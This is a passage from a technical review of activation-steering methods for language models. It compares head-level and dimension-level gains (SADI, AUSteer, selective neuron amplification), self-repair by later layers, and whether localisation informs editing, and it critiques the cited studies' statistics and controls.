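| The same four and two harmful ones | Lower than the four alone |

For the single-dimension condition, they tested every fourth dimension of the head, 32 of 128 in total. They found the same mixture of helpful and harmful dimensions in two other heads and in the feed-forward parts of two layers.

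They apparently found dimension 84 with the same questions they used to score it, since the unedited accuracy in this experiment, 70.52%, is exactly what they report for the full BoolQ test set of 3,270 questions. With that many questions, accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Even if none of the 32 dimensions had a real effect, the best might beat the unedited model by up to about 1.6 points by chance.

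Editing dimension 84 raised the score by 4 points over the unedited model, so the effect is probably real. But that is only 0.83 points, or 27 questions, more than SADI gained on the whole head, and choosing the best of 32 could easily account for the difference. The same caution applies to the combination of four dimensions, since the researchers picked those for their individual scores. Choosing the dimensions on half the questions and scoring them on the other half would give a fair comparison.

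It is also unclear what dimension 84 improves. On a question whose answer was yes, amplifying it made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, while dimensions 44 and 100 favoured irrelevant or wrong words. If the unedited model answers "no" too often, an edit that favours "yes" on every question will raise accuracy without improving the model's reading comprehension. Scoring questions separately by whether the correct answer is yes or no would show whether this happened.

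### Choosing dimensions by counting

The method that the researchers propose, AUSteer, does not choose dimensions by their test scores. It uses up to 1,000 pairs of examples, each consisting of a question with a correct answer and the same question with an incorrect one, and works as follows:

1. For each dimension, record the activation x on both examples of every pair.
2. Count the share of pairs in which x is higher with the correct answer (r⁺) and the share in which it is lower (r⁻).
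3. Score the dimension by the larger of the two shares, and select the k dimensions with the highest scores in the whole network.
4. Multiply each selected activation by a gain g:

   g = 1 + αr⁺ if r⁺ is larger, and g = 1 − αr⁻ otherwise

Activations tend to grow with depth, so ranking dimensions by average difference would favour late layers. Counting avoids this because a share of pairs means the same thing at every depth. A dimension unrelated to the task should score about 0.5.

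If α is 10, a dimension that is higher with the correct answer in 80% of pairs gets a gain of 1 + 8 = 9, and one that is lower in 80% of pairs gets 1 − 8 = −7. These gains are far larger in magnitude than the 0.9 to 1.3 used for heads. The best values of α ranged from 8 to 100 across tasks and models. At these strengths, the edit flips the sign of every dimension that is usually lower with the correct answer, although the paper describes it as preserving the sign of each activation.

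Negative activations cause another problem. Suppose a dimension is −1 with the correct answer and −3 with the incorrect one. It counts as higher with the correct answer, so it gets a gain of 9, which turns −1 into −9, past the incorrect answer's −3. The method works well in practice, so perhaps most of the selected dimensions avoid this case, or the search for the best settings makes up for it. Adding a fixed amount instead of applying a gain avoids this flaw, but it lowered average accuracy on Gemma 2 from 83.96% to 82.05%.

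The table gives average accuracy over the five tests. AUSteer edited at most 100 dimensions.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma 2, 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.01% | 78.21% | 78.64% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 58.47% | 81.11% | 80.63% |
| Inference-time intervention | 58.97% | 81.17% | 80.16% |
| SADI, heads | 59.49% | 82.05% | 80.80% |
| AUSteer, dimensions in heads | 59.64% | 82.83% | 83.21% |
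| AUSteer, dimensions in feed-forward parts | 61.34% | 83.96% | 81.50% |

The better version of AUSteer leads on every model, but which version is better varies by model. Comparing SADI with the version of AUSteer that edits heads is the fairest test of finer selection, because both edit the same kind of component. In that comparison, AUSteer leads by 0.15 points on Llama, 0.78 on Gemma and 2.41 on Qwen. Some of the tests have only 300 to 500 questions, which gives these averages a standard error of just under one point, so only the lead on Qwen is clearly larger than chance would easily produce. The feed-forward version gained more on Llama and Gemma, but it changes the location of the edit as well as its size.

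The researchers searched for the best α and k separately for each task, but this does not seem to have inflated the results much. On Llama, a quick search with 100 validation questions gave an average of 61.03%, compared with 61.34% from the full search. AUSteer also improved larger models, though these had less room for improvement. Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 89.54% to 90.67% on BoolQ and from 78.14% to 79.95% on WinoGrande.

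The researchers also tested whether it is better to raise important dimensions or lower unimportant ones. On COPA, where the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects, lowering unimportant dimensions raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 70.8% to 71.6%, whereas AUSteer raised it to 82.8%. But the lowered dimensions were those with the lowest scores, which hardly distinguish correct from incorrect answers. The result supports leaving irrelevant dimensions alone. It doesn't show much about lowering harmful ones, and AUSteer itself gives negative gains to some of the dimensions it selects.

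### Amplifying neurons in GPT-2

Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, propose that models sometimes fail at tasks because the neurons that could solve them activate too weakly. They compare each feed-forward neuron's average activation on examples of a task with its average on neutral text. They then take the neurons in one layer with the largest increase on the task and multiply their outputs by a gain.

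Their main study tested GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) on twelve tasks, covering arithmetic, poetry, code and logic at three levels of difficulty each. For each task they tried all 24 layers, seven neuron counts from 3 to 25, and twelve gains from 1.1 to 2.4. That makes 2,016 settings per task and 24,192 in total. For each setting they measured only the probability of a single correct next token.

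The paper reports relative gains, of up to 70.3%. The table converts the best result for each task into probabilities.

| Task | Before | After | Relative gain | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, easy | 2.56% | 3.29% | 28.4% | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic, medium | 0.63% | 0.72% | 13.5% | 0.09 |
| Arithmetic, hard | 0.32% | 0.37% | 15.7% | 0.05 |
| Poetry, easy | 15.17% | 17.25% | 13.7% | 2.08 |
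| Poetry, medium | 6.60% | 7.35% | 11.3% | 0.75 |
| Poetry, hard | 6.30% | 10.73% | 70.3% | 4.43 |
| Code, easy | 51.14% | 54.03% | 5.7% | 2.89 |
| Code, medium | 31.96% | 33.65% | 5.3% | 1.69 |
| Code, hard | 36.67% | 39.13% | 6.7% | 2.46 |
| Logic, easy | 42.50% | 46.44% | 9.3% | 3.94 |
| Logic, medium | 47.37% | 50.63% | 6.9% | 3.26 |
| Logic, hard | 34.63% | 37.08% | 7.1% | 2.45 |

The probabilities are low even in the clearest successes the paper reports. With the best of 2,016 settings, the model assigned a probability of about 3% to the right answer to an easy arithmetic problem.

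Akhtar and colleagues conclude that amplification helps most when the model starts out unsure, but this depends on how the gain is measured. Across tasks, the rank correlation between starting probability and relative gain is −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. A relative gain divides by the starting probability, so the same increase looks larger for an unsure model. With gains measured in percentage points, the correlation is +0.71, so tasks where the model starts out more confident tend to benefit more.

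Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are more neutral than either measure because they treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. On this scale, ten of the twelve tasks gained between 0.08 and 0.16, while easy arithmetic gained 0.26 and hard poetry gained 0.58. The best edit therefore had a small and fairly similar effect on most tasks, and starting confidence mattered less than the paper suggests.

The evidence that the method finds task-specific neurons is also mixed. Averaged over all settings, arithmetic improved most with edits to layer 8, which the paper describes as specialised for arithmetic. But the best single settings for easy, medium and hard arithmetic were in layers 8, 22 and 0 respectively.

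A second experiment, in which the model had to label film reviews as positive or negative, produced much larger effects. The researchers amplified ten neurons in layer 21 associated with one of the two labels. With a gain of 12, accuracy on the 66 reviews where the model had been least certain rose from 34.8% to 93.9%. However, the researchers used each review's correct label to choose which ten neurons to amplify. The result shows that amplifying a few neurons can change the model's choice between two words when that choice is close, but it doesn't show that this makes the model better at judging reviews.

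On the 45 reviews where the model had been most certain, accuracy stayed at 84.4% at every gain. About seven of these answers were wrong, and they stayed wrong even though the researchers amplified the neurons for the correct label.

### Selected components against all the rest

Few experiments directly compare chosen components with unchosen ones. In a pilot study on GPT-2 Small, Akhtar and colleagues doubled the output of every neuron in layer 1, and the probability of correct arithmetic answers rose by 15.3%. Amplifying 15 selected neurons in the same layer by a factor of 2.5 raised it by 140.8%. Both are relative increases from a probability near zero. A starting probability of 0.1%, for example, would rise to about 0.12% in the first case and 0.24% in the second.

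This comparison is biased towards selection, because it sets the best of 192 selective settings against a single whole-layer setting with a lower gain. The researchers did not run a fair test, which would try several gains on every layer and also amplify 15 randomly chosen neurons. The whole-layer gain still helped a little, so amplifying a layer isn't always harmful. When the model was already leaning towards a wrong answer, this gain made it more confident in that answer, but a gain on selected neurons could do the same.

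AUSteer was tested against random selection, a control that Akhtar and colleagues lack. On Gemma 2, editing random dimensions raised average accuracy from 78.21% to 79.08%, while editing the dimensions AUSteer selects raised it to 83.96%. Selecting dimensions by the size of their activation difference, as SADI does, gave 83.12%. The choice of dimensions therefore matters a great deal, but the exact selection rule seems to matter much less.

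*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* also applied its method to more and more dimensions, in order of their scores. The table shows Llama-2-7B's accuracy on COPA.

| Dimensions edited | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Fewer than 100 | 82.8% |
| 200 | 77.2% |
| 500 | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 70.8% |
| 5,000 | 70.4% |
| 10,000 | 70.4% |

Editing all 131,072 dimensions never beat the unedited model, even after an extensive search for the best strength. This is the clearest evidence that applying gains to many dimensions can lose the benefit of applying them to a few. The edit differs from whole-layer amplification, though, because it covered every layer and gave each dimension its own gain, which was sometimes negative. The broadest edits also scored suspiciously close to the unedited model, probably because their best strengths were so low that the edits hardly changed anything.

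These comparisons all measure improvement on the target task, but side effects matter just as much to the claim that whole-layer amplification is too blunt. The number of edited dimensions is a poor guide to side effects, because a narrower edit can change the output more. Suppose all 128 activations in a head have a size of 1. Multiplying one of them by 13 changes the head's output by a vector of length 12, whereas multiplying all of them by 1.1 changes it by a vector of length about 1.1. When people rated the fluency and diversity of open-ended answers from 1 to 5, AUSteer scored only 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than SADI. There is still no comparison of side effects between methods that change behaviour equally.

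Applying a single gain to a whole layer is probably inefficient, because heads in the same model, and dimensions in the same head, can push an answer in opposite directions. This is a much weaker objection to a steering vector that covers the full width of the residual stream. A difference-of-means vector is largest in the dimensions where good and bad examples differ most and close to zero where they don't, so it already selects dimensions. That may be why contrastive activation addition, which edits all 4,096 dimensions at one layer of Llama-2-7B, did about as well as shifting selected heads.

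## Why a well-chosen component may still fail to control behaviour

Researchers usually choose components by a measurement, such as how well a head's output separates good answers from bad ones, and expect editing the top scorers to change the behaviour. The edit can fail even if the measurement is accurate. The component may reflect the behaviour without causing it, later layers may offset the edit, or the model may also use the component for other tasks. An edit elsewhere may also work better.

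### Heads that differ between right and wrong answers

Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, turned down attention heads in two small models, Gemma 4 E2B (about 2.3 billion effective parameters) and Qwen3.5-0.8B, to try to make them hedge more appropriately or check their own work. Sadasivan ranked the heads by comparing activations at the last token of correct and wrong answers. One ranking used the difference in average activation size between the two groups. The other, used only on Qwen, subtracted one group's average activation from the other's and projected each answer's activation onto the resulting direction.

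The top heads in the second ranking had a Cohen's d above 1.3, meaning that the two groups' averages were more than 1.3 standard deviations apart. That is normally a large difference, but the averages pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.998.

The next step was to multiply the top heads' outputs by a gain below 1. The table shows what happened.

| Model | Intended change | Effect on the behaviour | Effect on content |
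|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Better hedging | None | 7 points worse |
| Gemma 4 E2B | More self-checking | Wrong direction | None |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Better hedging | Inconsistent across settings | Fell, then recovered |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, new random seed | Better hedging | Wrong direction | Worse |

The first Qwen run looked promising, but the second did not reproduce its result. The heads with high d values were among those the size ranking had picked in layers 11, 19 and 23, so the Qwen runs in effect tested them too.

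Sadasivan concludes from the parallel averages that these heads do not separate right from wrong answers at all, and that the high d is an artefact. That may be right, but two groups can have nearly parallel averages and still be well separated. Suppose the averages are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and answers in each group have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the second dimension. The cosine similarity of the averages is 0.98, yet d in that dimension is 4 and the groups hardly overlap.

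A more likely artefact comes from using the same answers both to find the direction and to measure the separation along it. With 50 answers per group and 128 independent dimensions of pure noise, this procedure gives a d of about 2.3. Real activations have fewer independent dimensions, so the figure would be lower, but noise could still easily produce 1.3. Picking the best of many heads inflates d further.

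Even a real difference in a head's activations would be weak evidence that editing the head can control behaviour, because the difference was measured at the end of the answer. By then the model has already written the text, and the activations may differ only because the text does.

Testing on new answers reveals the first problem. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a classifier read Gemma's final-layer state and predicted whether a cooking answer was correct. Its cross-validated score was 0.683 on 100 answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.516 on 193 new prompts. The new prompts were evidently harder, since Gemma got 28.5% of them right compared with 58% before, so part of the drop may be due to the change of questions.

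A researcher can find out whether a head causes a behaviour only by changing the head and measuring the behaviour. Lee and colleagues chose heads this way in SEAL, and turning down the harmful ones made retrieval much more accurate. Both studies turned heads down, so how they chose them could plausibly explain the different outcomes, though the models and tasks also differed. The study with the negative result covered only two small models and one subject, and it did not test amplification.

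### Later layers can offset the change

Editing a component that causes a behaviour can still change that behaviour less than expected, because later layers compensate for the edit. Researchers call this self-repair and first studied it by removing components.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on an unrelated prompt, then measured how much every later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred answer. In their examples, after the replacement, a later attention layer raised the score more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower it, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

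Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead, and used ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, and measure

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Self-repair appeared in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing the head sometimes even improved the prediction.

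Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. A few feed-forward neurons that had been counteracting the head also do so less once it is removed, but these neurons differ between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so silencing a fixed set of neurons would not prevent the repair.

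### From removal to amplification

Some of these mechanisms should also weaken amplification, and normalisation certainly can. Suppose a head supplies the first dimension of a stream (3, 4), which has length 5. Scaling the stream to length 1 makes that dimension 3/5 = 0.6. Doubling the head's output gives (6, 4), which has length 7.2, so the first dimension becomes 0.83 after scaling. The next part of the network therefore receives only 39% more from the head, and the second dimension has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.55.

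Backup heads start working only when another head is missing, so they have nothing to turn off when that head gets stronger. In the closest test to amplifying a single head, Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to the residual stream that the head reads. Some heads then contributed less and others more. For one head in GPT-2 Medium, the contribution fell in proportion to the amount added. This test shows how a head reacts when its own output is already in the stream, which is not quite the same as how later layers react to an amplified head.

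Evidence from more recent models is clearer, though it concerns whole layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream in seven model families. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's update tends to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern.

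One experiment, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, changed the size of a layer's update before the next layer received it, to test whether the next layer responds to that update. Doubling the update made the next layer oppose it more strongly, while removing it often made the next layer push in the missing direction instead, most strongly in the early layers. Compensation therefore works in both directions here. The opposition grew almost in proportion to the update up to a gain of 2 (twice the normal size). In the detailed results, it generally began to weaken only above a gain of 3.

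These measurements give the angle between the two updates but don't show how much of the extra activation remains. A second analysis comes closer to measuring that. If an edit adds a small amount x along some direction, the next layer adds about λx along the same direction, leaving (1 + λ)x. Patrawala and colleagues looked at the fifty directions that contributed most to an update, which account for a little over 15% of its variance, and found that λ clustered around −1 and around 0.5. An extra 0.4 would vanish where λ is −1 and grow to 0.6 where λ is 0.5. The analysis covers responses to small changes, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of a gain of 2 or more.

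Two components in the same layer could therefore respond very differently to the same gain. For the same reason, gains tested on GPT-2, as in the work by Akhtar and colleagues, may have met less resistance than they would in many newer models. Selected gains can still be useful despite this resistance. AUSteer's gains improved Gemma 2 and SEAL's improved Mistral, and both models belong to affected families.

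The practical test of a component is the model's final output under the gain one intends to use. Testing only by removal can mislead, because a head with a good backup looks unimportant when removed, even if amplifying it would help. Learning the gains by gradient descent, as SEAL does, accounts for compensation automatically, because training adjusts each gain according to its effect on the final output, which includes any compensation by later layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, steering along directions that the next layer does not cancel, but have not tried it.

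### Components that several tasks share

An edit that reaches its target can also damage other abilities. In GPT-2, Akhtar and colleagues amplified neurons that were more active on a task than on neutral text. Multiplying the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 reduced poetry fluency by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 did not noticeably affect arithmetic.

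Depth may explain this. An edit in layer 8 changes what layers 9 to 23 receive, including the layer 21 neurons that matter for poetry. An edit in layer 21 comes too late to change anything layers 0 to 20 compute at that token. If the model has finished its arithmetic by then, the edit can only affect how the last two layers use the result and how the sum of all the updates turns into a prediction.

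A late edit can disturb less of the model's computation than an early one, but it can still cause errors. Amplified neurons in layer 21 add to the final state whenever they are active, and could outweigh the signal for a correct answer. In longer texts, the edit can also change which words the model picks, and those words can disturb later arithmetic.

The experiment is weak evidence for the asymmetry. In the main study, the model gave correct arithmetic answers a probability of only 0.3% to 2.6%, so if the interference test used the same measure, arithmetic scores could hardly have fallen. Medium and hard poetry started below 7%, so they could not have lost 8 points on that measure. Either "fluency" means something else, the loss is relative, or it concerns only easy poetry. The paper gives no sample size for the test, and elsewhere it says the layer 8 edit had almost no effect on poetry.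 A convincing test would apply each edit to every task, edit random neurons from the same layers for comparison, and report changes in log-odds.

In the same paper's sentiment experiment, Akhtar and colleagues compared film reviews with neutral text and found that 53% of the neurons they flagged for positive and negative sentiment were the same. These neurons presumably respond to reviews or to opinions in general, so amplifying them would strengthen both answers. When the researchers compared positive reviews directly with negative ones, they found two sets of ten neurons with no overlap.

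Choosing suitable comparison text can thus remove some of the sharing. A researcher can also penalise side effects while learning the gains, as Stoehr and colleagues did when they trained theirs not to affect unrelated tokens. If a component does serve both tasks, a steering gate can restrict the edit to tokens where the model is performing the target task. The gate doesn't help when one text needs both tasks, such as a poem that contains a sum.

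### Where information is and where edits work

Finding the place that holds some information seems an obvious first step towards changing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
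2. Random noise added to the name of the landmark lowers this to 0.001.
3. The software restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

They then rewrote the fact with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one feed-forward part, and checked whether edits worked better at layers with strong tracing results. Across 652 facts, the edits worked no better at those layers. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

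The 0.1% is weaker evidence than it seems, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident in it. In those tests the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute.

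How far this applies to activation edits depends on the edit. ROME computes new content that produces the desired answer, and that content can work from many places in the model. An optimised steering vector is similar. A gain can only scale what a component already writes, so location should matter more for gains. The large advantage of AUSteer's chosen dimensions over random ones supports this.

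Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a similar test on activations. They repeated inference-time intervention on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, editing the 16 heads whose probes best identified true answers. With ordinary difference-of-means vectors, editing these heads worked clearly better than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads, many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

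They then trained the edits to make true answers more likely than false ones. After this training, the random sets of heads often did as well as the chosen heads, and about as well as an edit trained across all heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, none of which had a high probe score. The chosen heads kept only a slight lead on multiple-choice questions.

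These trained edits are less local than they sound. Each one writes through the selected heads only, but its strength depends on the outputs of all the heads in the layer:

change = (a · o) × W b

Here o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, a is a trained vector that extracts information from them, b is the trained vector for the selected heads, and W maps the result into the residual stream. Only b is restricted to the selected heads. The edit can therefore take information from other heads in the layer and add it through a selected head that has no information about truth. Restricting a in the same way would show how much this matters.

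Probes are still a reasonable way to choose heads if only a simple steering vector is available. With enough data to train an edit, the choice matters much less, and testing edits in several places on held-out questions is better than relying on one localisation score. A successful edit doesn't prove in either case that the behaviour resides where the edit was made.

### When to use a direction across the whole layer

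If many components each carry a small part of a behaviour, editing a few of them is inefficient. Suppose later layers measure a behaviour by adding up 100 activations and dividing the sum by 10, and the aim is to raise the result by 2. The table compares three ways to do it.

| Activations edited | Added to each | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.3 |
| All 100 | 0.2 | 2 |

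All three edits change the behaviour equally, but the narrowest edit vector is ten times as long as the widest and pushes one activation far outside its usual range. A layer-wide steering vector is the better choice here. If later layers instead depended on only one of the activations, changing the other 99 would only cause side effects.

Researchers cannot determine from the number of large entries in a steering vector whether its effect comes from a few heads or many, because a single head can write to every dimension of the residual stream. Editing the heads separately and then together is more informative. If a few heads produce nearly the whole effect at a moderate strength, it makes sense to edit only those. If the effect grows slowly as more heads are added, a layer-wide vector probably does less damage.

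A layer-wide vector passes through the later layers, so compensation and interference can affect it too. Sadasivan's two models would be useful for testing one, because turning down selected heads failed there and the paper does not test edits to the residual stream. If a layer-wide vector improves hedging without making the content worse, the behaviour is probably too widely distributed for a few heads to control.
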